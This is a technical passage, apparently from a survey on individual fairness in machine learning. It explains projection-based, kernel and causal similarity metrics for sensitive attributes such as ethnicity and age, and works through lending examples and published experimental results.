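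The result also depends on the units of measurement. If the lender recorded the neighbourhood index in half standard deviations, every value of the index would double, and its weight in the logistic regression would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The sensitive direction would become (0.6, 0.4). The distance between A and B would then be 1.0 instead of 0, even though the applicants were the same, because stretching one axis changes which directions are at right angles. Yurochkin and colleagues and Benussi and colleagues both rescale the continuous features before they fit anything. Rescaling is common in statistics, but here it affects who counts as comparable.

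### How much a few directions capture

Yurochkin and colleagues removed a three-dimensional sensitive subspace from the features in the Adult dataset and trained a neural network on what was left. When they tested it on copies of each person that differed only in gender and race, the network necessarily classified the copies the same way, because the removed subspace contained the gender and race axes. A network trained on the original features gave matching classifications for 86.5% of people.

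When the copies differed only in whether the person was recorded as a husband or a wife, the classification stayed the same for 86.8% of people, barely more than the 84.8% for the unprojected network. "Husband" and "wife" reveal gender almost perfectly, but they have their own columns, and the difference between them lies outside the span of the three directions, so the two copies remain a positive distance apart. One could add that difference as a fourth direction, but would have to identify it first. The projection lowered the average of the accuracies on high and low earners only from 82.9% to 82.7%, which suggests that other columns still held most of the information needed for the classification.

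Sensitive directions can also come from examples that should count as the same, without any record of a sensitive attribute. Yurochkin and colleagues tried this with a classifier that labels words, each a vector of 300 numbers, as positive or negative. A person's name should not affect the result, so any two names should be at distance zero. They took about 11,000 popular baby names from New York City, found the 50 directions along which the names varied most, and projected them out before training. The gap between typically White and typically African-American names, measured as the difference in average log-odds of "positive", fell from 7.0 to 1.0. The gap between male and female names fell from 5.6 to 2.0, and accuracy fell from 95% to 94%.

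The choice of names used to define the sensitive directions also affected biases other than those between names. When Yurochkin and colleagues instead used the 94 names in the test itself, a training method built around the distance nearly eliminated the gaps between those names. But the program still rated "Let's go get Italian food" above "Let's go get Mexican food" by 1.11. That gap was 0.23 when the directions came from the long list and 4.10 with no correction. The researchers warn that directions chosen too specifically may not generalise.

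### Reduced weights in place of zero

The projector gives each direction a weight of either 0 or 1. That suits an attribute that should have no influence, but some attributes may reasonably have a limited one. Age is an obvious candidate, since in car insurance, for example, young drivers may make more claims. A Mahalanobis distance can give the sensitive direction any weight θ between 0 and 1 if one replaces S with

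Σ = S + θvvᵀ.

With θ = 0.25 in the lending example, A and B are at distance √0.25 = 0.5. The distance between A and C stays at 1 because they do not differ along the sensitive direction. The lender can now restore some of what the projection removed from its score, which was (1, 0.5) − (0.4, −0.3) = (0.6, 0.8). Adding back 40% of this gives weights of (0.64, 0.02). A then scores 0.66, B 1.06 and C 1.16. B's advantage over A is 0.4, within the limit of 0.5 for L = 1. The neighbourhood index no longer has an odd negative weight, but it now barely affects the score.

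A simpler version gives each feature its own weight θᵢ and adds up the weighted differences. Benussi and colleagues describe a family of such distances,

d(x, x′) = (Σ θᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives a plain sum and p = 2 a weighted Euclidean distance. They set θᵢ to zero for the sensitive features and suggest adjusting the other weights to how strongly each feature correlates with the sensitive ones. A strong proxy could then count for little without disappearing. Their own experiments used only a cruder version, with one common weight for all the non-sensitive features, so they don't show how well graded weights work.

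The same formula can give age a small weight. With p = 1 and a weight of 0.01 per year, two drivers aged 30 and 50 who are otherwise identical are at distance 0.2, so their chances of getting a particular offer may differ by at most 0.2. The allowance for a continuous attribute grows with the difference, so ten years can count twice as much as five, whereas a graded weight on gender would set one fixed allowance between men and women. Choosing the weight per year is a moral and practical judgement.

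### What is lost when age is cut into bins

Splitting age into bins loses much of the detail that a graded distance can express. If the bins are split at 25, as in the German credit data, with an allowance of 0.2 between them, predictions for otherwise identical people aged 25 and 26 may differ by up to 0.2, but predictions for those aged 26 and 70 must be equal. If the distance instead allowed a difference of 0.01 per year of age, the limits would be 0.01 for the first pair and 0.44 for the second.

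Splitting age into more bins doesn't necessarily help. If each decade has its own yes-or-no column, as is usual for categories, all decades are equally far apart. Someone aged 29 is as far from someone aged 31 as from someone aged 75. This encoding loses the order of the decades, and one would have to add it back by hand.

Binning also makes the sensitive direction harder to estimate. If age and another feature jointly follow a normal distribution, splitting age at its median lowers its correlation with that feature by a fifth. The estimated direction may still be correct on average, but estimating it equally well requires more data.

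*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* reports experiments on how binning limits group fairness. The researchers tested several existing methods that recode people's features to reveal little about a sensitive attribute. They first split age into two groups in the Adult dataset. Beyond a certain point, enforcing fairness between the two groups more strongly did not make the predictions less dependent on exact age. The researchers also tried finer bins with one of the methods. It stopped improving beyond 10 bins in Adult and 3 in the crime data, and it did worse throughout than a method that kept the attribute continuous.

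Researchers may bin continuous sensitive attributes more because of the methods available than because the subject matter calls for it. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2026) points out that social scientists commonly record race as a percentage of a community's population, whereas machine learning researchers often turn the percentage into categories. It also cites a survey of age bias in AI systems that lists treating age as a category among the problems.

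### Dependence measures for continuous attributes

Even with a continuous attribute, a linear regression detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose that average income rises until the age of 50 and then falls, so that 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds earn equally little. A regression of age on income may then give a coefficient close to zero, and the sensitive subspace would not capture the relationship, even though a high income would still suggest that someone is middle-aged. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) gives the textbook example of this problem. If U is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ordinary correlation between U and U² is zero, although U determines U² completely.

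One response is to measure dependence in a way that covers curved relationships. The Rényi correlation, also called the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi or HGR coefficient, is

HGR(U, V) = the largest correlation between f(U) and g(V), over all functions f and g.

If no pair of functions attains the maximum, the coefficient is the supremum over all pairs. It equals 1 for U and U² because f can be the squaring function. It is zero if and only if the two variables are independent (*Rényi Fair Inference*, 2019). That paper used the coefficient as a penalty for categorical attributes and left continuous ones for later work.

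Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, addressed continuous attributes. They trained a predictor to keep both its error and a penalty low. The penalty is based on the Rényi correlation between the predictions and the attribute, which is the highest correlation achievable between a function f of the predictions and a function g of the attribute. Because they could not search all such functions, they penalised an upper bound, estimated from the smoothed distributions of predictions and attribute. Grari and colleagues instead trained two neural networks to find the f and g with the highest correlation, while a third learned to predict accurately and keep that correlation low.

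The penalty enforces different conditions depending on the variables chosen. In Grari and colleagues' example, a car insurer finds that young drivers make more claims. If prices must be independent of age, the average price has to be the same at every age, so older drivers generally pay more than their claims cost and younger drivers pay less. If only the insurer's errors must be independent of age, young drivers can pay more on average, provided the insurer does not systematically overcharge or undercharge any age. *FairReweighing* uses another condition, separation, which requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome. It measures violations by how much information the attribute and the prediction share once the outcome is known.

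*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* proposes an alternative to the Rényi correlation, the expectation of integral probability metrics (EIPM). The method first recodes each person's features x as a new vector z, called a representation. For each age s, it compares the distribution of z among people of that age with the distribution among everyone. An integral probability metric measures the gap between two distributions as the largest difference in averages that any function from a chosen set can produce:

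IPM(P, Q) = the largest |average of v under P − average of v under Q|, over all functions v in the set.

The EIPM is the average of this gap over all ages, weighted by how common each age is. For any predictor in the chosen set that is built on z, the difference between its average prediction at each age and its overall average prediction, averaged over ages, is at most the EIPM. The guarantee also covers predictors built later, which is useful if different companies will use the same representation.

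A dataset may contain only one person of any exact age, so the method estimates the gap by including people of nearby ages, with less weight the further their age is from s. In simulations with 100 people each, this was clearly more accurate than sorting people into two, three or four bins. The bias of the binned estimate grew with the number of bins. One likely reason is that smaller bins have noisier distributions, and the noise inflates the measured gap.

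Dependence measures constrain a population, whereas a similarity metric constrains pairs of people. The difference shows up among four applicants who are identical except for age (30 or 60) and whether they have savings.

| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Age 30 | score 1 | score 0 |
| Age 60 | score 0 | score 1 |

At each age, half of the applicants score 1 and half score 0, so the scores are independent of age. The Rényi correlation between score and age is zero, as is the EIPM if one treats the score as the representation. But the two applicants with savings differ only in age, and one scores 1 and the other 0. Under a distance that gives no weight to age and full weight to savings, these two applicants are at distance zero, so their scores violate individual fairness as badly as possible.

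Conversely, a rule that gives 1 to everyone with savings and 0 to everyone else treats both pairs alike, but its scores depend on age if savings are more common at 60 than at 30. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether savings should count as a legitimate reason for the score or as a proxy for age. The projector distance treats any combination of features that predicts the sensitive attribute as a proxy, and it estimates those combinations from a population. A lender that expands into a city where neighbourhood reveals less about ethnicity would therefore get a different distance there, even between the same two applicants.

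### Removing non-linear traces from the distance

Projection can be extended to curved relationships, but the linear version first needs a refinement, because one round may not remove even all the linear traces of the sensitive attribute. In the lending example, suppose that income and the neighbourhood index have a correlation of 0.5, and that the features follow normal distributions with the same shape in both ethnic groups. Logistic weights of (0.6, 0.8) then imply that the differences between the groups' averages in income and in neighbourhood index are in the ratio 1.0 to 1.1. On this scale, projection reduces the gap between the groups' average scores from 1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.55 to 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.07. Iterative null-space projection deals with the remaining gap by fitting a new regression on the projected features, removing the new direction and repeating.

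Störck and colleagues extend this procedure to curved relationships by means of a kernel, a function that measures how alike two feature vectors are. They use

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ|x − x′|²),

which equals 1 for identical people and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. A mathematical result makes kernels useful here. One can represent each of the n people in the data by a vector g of n numbers, such that the inner product g·g′ (multiply matching entries and add up) equals k(x, x′) for every pair. A straight line in the space of these vectors can correspond to a complicated curve in the original features. A linear regression on g can therefore pick up the hump-shaped relationship between income and age.

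Each round then has three steps:

1. Predict the sensitive attribute from g with a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty α on large coefficients. Call the coefficient vector w.
2. Remove the part of each g that lies along w, exactly as the projector S does for ordinary features.
3. Use the new vectors g in the next round.

Störck and colleagues show that one never has to compute the vectors g. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values for all pairs, p the list of everyone's values of the attribute, and c = (K + αI)⁻¹p. Each round replaces K with

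K − (Kc)(Kc)ᵀ / (cᵀKc).

The result is again a valid kernel, so any prediction method that needs only kernel values can use it. The same transformation applies to people who were not in the original data. Every valid kernel also defines a distance, d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). After the projection, this is the earlier formula for the fair distance with g in place of x. Two people whose vectors g differ only in the removed directions are at distance zero. Störck and colleagues evaluated their method with group-level measures and did not use this distance to compare pairs of people.

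They tested the projected kernel on three regression tasks. The first was predicting a community's crime rate, with the percentage of Black residents as the sensitive attribute. The other two were predicting income and commuting time in Montana, with age as the sensitive attribute. They used the kernel in two standard methods, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance. They compared the results with those of a network with Mary and colleagues' penalty and an older kernel method that penalises dependence. The comparison covered the trade-off between average error and three fairness measures: the Rényi correlation, the variation in average predictions across values of the attribute, and a pairwise comparison of how predictions were ranked, taking true outcomes into account.

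The results varied by task. For income, support vector regression with the projected kernel generally gave the best trade-offs, but the ridge version did worse than the older kernel method. For crime, both rival methods achieved a lower Rényi correlation with a strong fairness adjustment, while the new support vector method was slightly ahead with a mild one. For commuting time, most methods did no better than predicting the average for everyone, even with no fairness adjustment. Support vector regression with the projected kernel was the exception, and it also became considerably fairer. The EIPM method had beaten its rivals in its own paper but did worse than the older kernel method here. Störck and colleagues gave it the same network design for every dataset, so better tuning might change that result.

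The most direct evidence that curved traces matter comes from the income task, where Störck and colleagues compared their kernel removal method with one that removed only linear directions from the original features. Both methods used the same kind of non-linear predictor. Linear removal made the predictions fairer at first, but then its error kept rising without further gain in fairness, even when they continued for 200 rounds. Kernel removal also increased the error, but fairness kept improving. The two methods differed more on the Rényi correlation and the pairwise measure than on average predictions.

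In the crime data, they also protected the percentages of Black and White residents together. Compared with protecting only the percentage of Black residents, this gave similar results for that percentage and slightly better trade-offs for the percentage of White residents. Protecting one already helped the other, as one would expect when the two are closely related.

α and the number of rounds determine how much other information is removed along with the attribute. In the crime data, a larger α changed the predictions more for the same number of rounds, so Störck and colleagues recommend a small α and more rounds. In each round, computing time grows with the cube of the number of people. An approximation reduces this time with little effect on the results, but the table K still has to fit in memory. For the 45,222 people in Adult, K would have about two billion entries. Störck and colleagues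 chose Montana because its dataset is small.

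## Distances derived from a causal model

The projector distance ignores every combination of features that predicts a sensitive attribute, even though the reason for the correlation can matter. Suppose the sensitive attribute is marital status, and married applicants earn more on average than unmarried ones. Employers may favour married staff, in which case part of a married person's income is due to the marriage. Or people with higher incomes may be more likely to marry, in which case they would earn the same if they were single. A lender arguably should discount the income difference in the first case and count it in the second. If income is the only feature, the projector discards it in both cases and puts all applicants at distance zero. The correlation can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a claim about what causes it.

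### Structural causal models

A structural causal model expresses such claims as equations. Each variable has one equation, which calculates it from its direct causes and a noise term for everything else that affects it. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The models in this section have no loops, and most assume that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden causes that affect several variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

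To calculate a counterfactual, one works out a person's noise terms, changes the sensitive attribute, and recalculates the other features with the same noise. The results for all values of the attribute are the person's counterfactual twins.

In the marriage example, suppose that half of all applicants are married, that incomes in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the married average is 0.8 higher. If marriage raises income, the model is

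income = 0.8 × married + U,

where "married" is 1 or 0 and U is the noise. If income affects marriage instead, each person first has an income and then marries with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.8 × income − 0.32))). With a suitable spread of incomes, the second model produces exactly the same data as the first.

### The causal fair metric

Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, derive a distance from a causal model. They assume additive noise, so each feature equals a function of its causes plus a noise term. Subtracting that function from the feature gives the noise. They compute the distance in three steps.

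1. For every feature except the sensitive attribute, calculate the person's noise term.
2. For the sensitive attribute, keep the observed value, but set the distance between any two values to zero.
3. Choose a distance for each remaining noise term and combine them, for instance as the square root of the sum of squares.

The second step uses the observed value because an intervention cuts the attribute off from its causes, so its noise term no longer determines its value.

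Three more invented applicants show what this does under the two models of marriage.

| Applicant | Married | Income | Noise if marriage raises income | Noise if income affects marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | yes | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| F | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G | no | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If marriage raises income, the distance is 0 between E and F and 0.8 between E and G. If income affects marriage, these two distances swap. The distance between F and G is 0.8 in both cases.

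Under the first model, E and F must get the same score although E earns more, while G may score higher than E on the same income, which many lenders would find odd. A score can do this only by using marital status, for example as income − 0.8 × married. That may amount to the direct classification by a protected trait that US lending law forbids.

Since the distance between twins is zero, individual fairness under this distance implies counterfactual fairness. Individual fairness also limits how differently a predictor may treat people who are close but not twins.

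Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the recipe with a general definition that does not need additive noise. A causal fair metric must give twins distance zero and change continuously with the noise of the non-sensitive features. They prove, mainly using the triangle inequality, that every such metric depends only on that noise. Because twins are at distance zero, replacing a person with one of their twins cannot change the distance to anyone else. One can therefore replace both people with twins that have the same value of the sensitive attribute, so that only their noise terms can differ.

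Effects can accumulate when one feature causes another. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, give this example, with gender coded as 1 for men and 0 for women:

education = gender + U₁,
income = gender + 2 × education + U₂.

A man with education 1 and income 1 has noise terms of 0 and −2. His female twin has education 0 and income −2. Their differences in education and income add up to 4, but their causal distance is zero. Adding up differences also magnifies small ones. An extra 0.05 of talent for education raises education by 0.05 and income by 0.10, which add up to 0.15.

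### Categorical and continuous attributes

A categorical attribute with K values gives each person K versions, one of which is the actual person. The 2023 paper works with categories and notes that the theory also holds for continuous attributes, which the 2024 definition covers explicitly. For age, the twins form a continuous line, so ages don't need to be grouped into bands. Suppose income = 0.02 × (age − 40) + U, where U is noise. A 30-year-old with an income of 0.3 and a 60-year-old with an income of 0.9 both have U = 0.5, so the distance between them is zero. If income rises until age 50 and then falls, a curved function of age replaces the linear one.

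For linear models and linear scores, twins receive equal scores exactly when the attribute's total effect on the score is zero. In the gender example, being male raises income by 3, of which 1 is direct and 2 comes through education. A score based on income alone therefore differs by 3 between twins, while income − 3 × gender gives them the same score. Ehyaei and colleagues conclude in the 2023 paper that a fair linear classifier can use only features that the attribute does not affect. But the second score uses income, which gender affects, and still gives twins equal scores because the effects cancel.

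The sensitive attribute's range matters if one trains a predictor to do well even after an adversary alters people's features within a limited budget of fair distance. Changing the attribute along with its effects uses none of this budget, because twins are at distance zero. Ehyaei and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that, in the linear case, a bounded attribute such as age adds only a limited amount to the worst-case error, so training can leave it a small total effect on the prediction. If the attribute is unbounded, that effect must be exactly zero, because any other value makes the worst-case error infinite.

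### What data cannot reveal about the metric

The marriage example shows that observational data may not determine the causal graph. The 2024 paper has a stronger result. If the sensitive attribute affects at least one other feature, no amount of observational or experimental data can determine the causal fair metric, even if the graph is known. One also needs to know the structural equations.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove this with a three-variable example, but two variables are enough to see why. Suppose that income in group 0 equals U, where U is symmetric around zero, and that income in group 1 is 1 + U in one model and 1 − U in another. Both models have the same graph and the same distribution of incomes in each group, and they predict the same averages and spreads for any experiment that assigns people to groups. But someone in group 0 with an income of 0.5 has a twin in group 1 who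 earns 1.5 under the first model and 0.5 under the second. More generally, people's income ranking is the same in both groups under the first model and reversed under the second. No experiment can show which model is right, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups under identical circumstances.

The result holds when the equations may take any form. Assuming additive noise rules out the second model, where the noise enters with a different sign in each group, and often makes it possible to estimate the metric. The 2025 paper bounds how much using an estimated metric can increase the predictor's error. Suppose that, with high probability, the estimated distance between any two people is off by at most a constant times N^(−η), where N is the number of people in the data. The trained predictor's worst-case error then exceeds the best achievable one by terms that shrink like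 N^(−1/2) and N^(−η). With η = 1/4, halving the second term takes sixteen times as much data. The assumption of additive noise still has to come from outside the data, and Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture all real causal relationships.

### Experiments with the metric

If the equations are unknown, one can try to learn the metric from pairs of people with labelled distances, perhaps based on human judgements. The 2024 paper tests whether a neural network can do this. It reports finding no real dataset with such labels, so the tests use 10,000 samples generated from an assumed causal model for sex, age and education in the Adult data, with labels calculated from that model. The network correctly classified whether two people were within 0.1 of each other 95% of the time after training on exact distances, 82% after training on labels of "near" or "far", and 62% after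 training on comparisons, which state which of two people is closer to a third. At a radius of 0.2, accuracy with comparisons rose to 81%. These tests show how well a network can recover a metric from clean labels, but real people's labels would be noisier and might not agree with any causal model.

The 2023 paper uses the metric to train a classifier. Its method, CAPIFY, penalises errors on a person's twins and abrupt changes in the classifier's output near that person. The researchers measured the "unfair area", the share of people for whom someone within distance 0.05 gets a different classification. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Besides Adult, they used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, and several wholly or partly simulated datasets.

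| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, CAPIFY | Unfair area, ordinary training | Unfair area, CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 78% | 21% | 7% |
| COMPAS | 68% | 63% | 21% | 6% |
| Loans (partly simulated) | 85% | 70% | 35% | 22% |
| Non-linear model (simulated) | 71% | 45% | 57% | 38% |

On the two real datasets, the unfair area fell by about two thirds or more, while accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. On the non-linear data, the classifier became less accurate than a coin toss, and more than a third of people were still in the unfair area. The unfair area also depends on the assumed causal model. If that model is wrong for Adult, a small unfair area is weak evidence that the classifier is fair to the people in the data.

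### When the attribute changes the shape of the data

With additive noise, a sensitive attribute can shift a feature but cannot change how strongly the feature responds to its own noise term. *Causal Manifold Fairness* (Rathore, 2026) considers attributes that also stretch or bend the data. Suppose the noise term for pay stands for talent. If one unit of talent raises pay by 1.5 units in one group and 1 unit in another, the same difference in talent appears as a larger difference in pay in the first group.

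Rathore uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses a person's features into a code z and a decoder D reconstructs the features from z. If J is the matrix of the decoder's slopes at z, then

G(z) = JᵀJ

measures how far the reconstructed features move when the code changes slightly in any direction. The decoder's second derivatives measure how this relationship bends. Training penalises three differences between a person and their twin: in their codes, in G, and in the second derivatives. The aim is for a small step in the code to correspond to the same change in features for both.

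The only test uses a simulated spiral whose radius is 1.5 times as large in one group as in the other. Compared with an ordinary autoencoder, the method reduced the average difference in G between twins from 16.4 to 0.018 and the difference in second derivatives from 4.3 to 0.046. The second reduction is about 94-fold, although Rathore describes both as roughly thousandfold. Accuracy on the prediction task fell from 100% to 99.5%, and the reconstruction error rose from 0.07 to 0.75.

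The contribution of the geometric penalties is unclear. Once a person and their twin have the same code, a decoder that takes only the code as input has the same slopes and second derivatives for both. The penalty on differences between codes could therefore have produced much of the improvement by itself, and Rathore does not report a test without the two geometric penalties. Training also requires each person's twin, which was available here because the data were simulated.

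### Allowed and disallowed causal paths

The causal fair metric discards every difference that a sensitive attribute causes, including some that may be relevant to the decision. For example, age affects how many previous offences a person has had time to commit, but a court may still consider that number relevant to the risk of reoffending. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user mark each causal path from the attribute to the outcome as allowed or disallowed. Here, the user could disallow the direct path from age to reoffending and allow the path through previous offences.

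Earlier definitions of this kind compare predictions at two values of the attribute, such as male and female. With age there are endless pairs of values to compare, so Edström and colleagues use slopes instead. They require two things of a predictor:

- Along a disallowed path, multiply the slopes of each step, such as the change in offences per year of age and the change in prediction per offence. The product must be zero everywhere.
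- Along an allowed path, the slope of each step must equal the corresponding slope in the real process, averaged over noise. If each extra offence raises the true risk by 2 percentage points, it must also raise the predicted risk by 2 points.

The second requirement prevents allowed features from becoming proxies. In one simulation, the outcome was −X + Z + W plus noise, where X was the protected attribute and both Z and W were correlated with it. When Edström and colleagues suppressed only the direct influence of X, they report that the predictor compensated by lowering the weights on Z and W from about 1 to about 0.5. The Lipschitz condition would not prevent this, because under a distance that ignores X and counts differences in Z and W, weights of 0.5 are as acceptable as weights of 1.

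The two requirements can conflict. For a direct disallowed path from x and a direct allowed path from w, a predictor can satisfy both exactly when

∂²E[Y | x, w, other causes] / ∂w ∂x = 0.

The effect of w on the average outcome must not depend on x. If expected repayment is 0.01 × age + 0.5 × income, a predictor can hold age fixed and keep the weight of 0.5 on income. But if income affects repayment more for older people, the correct slope on income depends on age, and a predictor that ignores age cannot match it. Edström and colleagues call this condition a strong assumption in practice.

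When the requirements conflict, their method finds a compromise. It trains an unconstrained neural network, then adjusts it with one penalty on slopes along disallowed paths and another on changes to slopes along allowed paths. They tested it on COMPAS, with race, sex and age as protected attributes. They disallowed the direct paths from these attributes and allowed the paths through previous offences and charge severity. The results are averages over 1,000 resampled versions of the data. The last column uses the unconstrained predictor's slopes as the standard.

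| Predictor | Accuracy | Size of disallowed slopes | Error in allowed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalty on disallowed slopes only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Both penalties, weaker on allowed slopes | 65% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Both penalties, equally strong | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Adding the second penalty preserved most of the legitimate influence of previous offences and charges without reducing accuracy, though some direct influence of the protected attributes remained. Slopes are less suitable for categorical attributes such as sex. With equally strong penalties, the slope for sex was 0.01, but switching a person's recorded sex changed the network's output by 0.11 on average. Edström and colleagues recommend direct comparisons for such attributes.

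### Disputes about the causal graph

Both the metric and the path-based definitions require someone to draw a causal graph. People may disagree about the graph, and data may not settle it. In the marriage example, two people with the same data can draw the arrow in opposite directions and so disagree about whether E resembles F or G.

One reply is to rely on less of the graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, groups the variables into clusters, such as medical results or physical test scores, and uses statistical tests to infer arrows between the clusters. The tests leave the direction of some arrows undetermined. The method then lists candidate sets of clusters to adjust for when estimating the attribute's effect, at least one of which is correct if the assumptions hold. During training, it calculates the predictor's unfairness with each set and penalises the largest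 value. In Chikahara's experiments on simulated and real data, the method balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods.

This deals with part of the disagreement, but the method still assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded features, and someone must decide which features an employer may legitimately use, such as strength tests for a physically demanding job. The method also handles only discrete attributes. It provides no distance between two people because it enforces a group-level condition, which is that the distribution of predictions should stay the same if one could set everyone's sensitive attribute while holding the legitimate features fixed.

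Applying the worst-case idea to distances can be very restrictive. Suppose a lender wants a score that is fair under both models of marriage. The first model requires E and F to get the same score, and the second requires E and G to get the same score. So F and G must also get the same score, although both models put them 0.8 apart. The same reasoning applies at every level of income, and if the score never falls as income rises, it has to be the same for everyone. For the score to rise with income, the lender must choose one model or accept some unfairness under the other.

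## When the condition can be satisfied

Giving everyone the same score satisfies the Lipschitz condition under every distance, because no two predictions differ. Dwork and colleagues note that some predictor therefore always satisfies the condition. A constant predictor is seldom useful, however, since a university could comply by rejecting every applicant. It can also be unfair in other ways. Räz gives the example of a flat income tax, which takes the same percentage from everyone even though losing a tenth of one's income is harder on people with small incomes.

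Even if an accurate predictor satisfies the condition, an algorithm may not be able to find one from a sample of people. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, constructed a task with a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate predictor that no efficient algorithm can find while guaranteeing fairness.

### The least possible error for two people

Take two people at distance d whose labels, the values a perfectly accurate predictor would give them, are y and y′. Suppose that y′ is larger by Δ. The condition lets the second prediction f′ exceed the first prediction f by at most Ld. If Δ is larger than Ld, the two errors must make up the difference:

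(f − y) + (y′ − f′) = Δ − (f′ − f) ≥ Δ − Ld.

The squares of two numbers that add up to at least s must add up to at least s²/2, with equality when both numbers are s/2. So

(f − y)² + (f′ − y′)² ≥ (Δ − Ld)² / 2.

In the lending example, with the original scores as labels, A has 1.5 and B has 2.5. If the distance ignores the sensitive direction for ethnicity, A and B are at distance zero, so the summed squared error is at least 1²/2 = 0.5 for any value of L. Predicting 2.0 for both applicants achieves this minimum. If the sensitive direction keeps a weight of 0.25, A and B are at distance 0.5. With L = 1, the bound then falls to 0.125, and the best predictions are 1.75 and 2.25.

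More data or a better algorithm cannot reduce the error below this bound, but the bound measures error against the labels. If prejudiced record-keeping lowered A's label, moving A's prediction away from that label may correct for the prejudice.

For a whole population, the benchmark is the most accurate unconstrained predictor, r(x) = E[Y | X = x]. If r satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the fairness constraint does not reduce accuracy. If r gives different values to people at distance zero from each other, a fair predictor must give them the same value, and the best choice is the average of their r values.

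Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, extends the two-person argument to all pairs on a fixed list of people. The question is how far one must move existing scores to make them fair, measured by the largest change to any one person's score. If the distances obey the triangle inequality, the answer is

½ × the largest value, over all pairs i and j, of |sᵢ − sⱼ| − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

or zero if no pair exceeds its limit. The worst pair alone determines the answer. A repair that achieves it gives each person i the midpoint between two numbers: the smallest value of sⱼ + L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and the largest value of sⱼ − L × d(xᵢ, xⱼ), over everyone j on the list, including i. Shah works with scores between 0 and 1, but the formulas also hold on the lender's scale. With L = 1 and the distance that ignores the sensitive direction, they give:

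| Applicant | Original score | Repaired score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.125 | +0.125 |
| D | 2.75 | 2.375 | −0.375 |

A and B form the worst pair, with an excess of 1, so at least one of their scores has to change by 0.5 or more. C's score could have stayed at 2.0, which would also have been fair next to the other three repaired scores. Several repairs can have the same largest change, so it is possible to choose the most accurate of them.

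If the distances violate the triangle inequality, Shah first replaces each one with the length of the shortest path through other people on the list. If x and y are at distance 1 but a third person is at distance 0.1 from both, the predictions for x and y can differ by at most 0.2L.

Sometimes a predictor has to satisfy more than one standard, as when the lender wanted to be fair under both causal models of marriage. Shah proves that for n people, satisfying several standards together can require changing a score by up to n − 1 times as much as the most demanding standard requires alone. In one example, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. One standard limits the gap between the first and second person, and between the third and fourth, to 0.05. The other sets the same limit between the second and third, and between the fourth and fifth. Satisfying either standard alone requires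 changing scores by 0.1. Together they limit every neighbouring gap, so the two end scores may differ by at most 0.2, and at least one of them must change by 0.4 or more.

### Which linear scores are fair

For a linear score wᵀx and a Mahalanobis distance with matrix Σ, one can state exactly when the condition holds. Write z for the difference between two people's features. The condition is

|wᵀz| ≤ L × √(zᵀΣz) for every z.

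It holds if and only if w lies in the range of Σ (the set of all vectors Σz) and

wᵀΣ⁺w ≤ L².

Here Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ along the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and is zero along the others. The proof has three steps.

1. If Σz = 0, people who differ by z are at distance zero, so wᵀz must also be 0. The weights w must therefore be at right angles to every direction that the distance ignores. For a symmetric matrix such as Σ, this is the same as lying in its range.
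2. For such a w, one can write wᵀz as the inner product of (Σ⁺)^½w and Σ^½z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most √(wᵀΣ⁺w) × √(zᵀΣz), and the second factor is the distance.
3. For z = Σ⁺w the two sides are equal, so no L smaller than √(wᵀΣ⁺w) will do.

The third step assumes that people can differ in every direction, which holds when the features vary freely.

The first requirement determines whether any L works, and the second gives the smallest one that does. The lender's original weights (1, 0.5) fail the first requirement because their inner product with the sensitive direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1 rather than 0. The projected weights (0.4, −0.3) satisfy it, with a smallest L of 0.5. If the sensitive direction keeps a weight of 0.25 in Σ, there is no ignored direction, so every linear score is fair for some L. The original score then needs an L of about 2.06. With L fixed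 at 1, the lender can restore at most 43% of what the projection removed.

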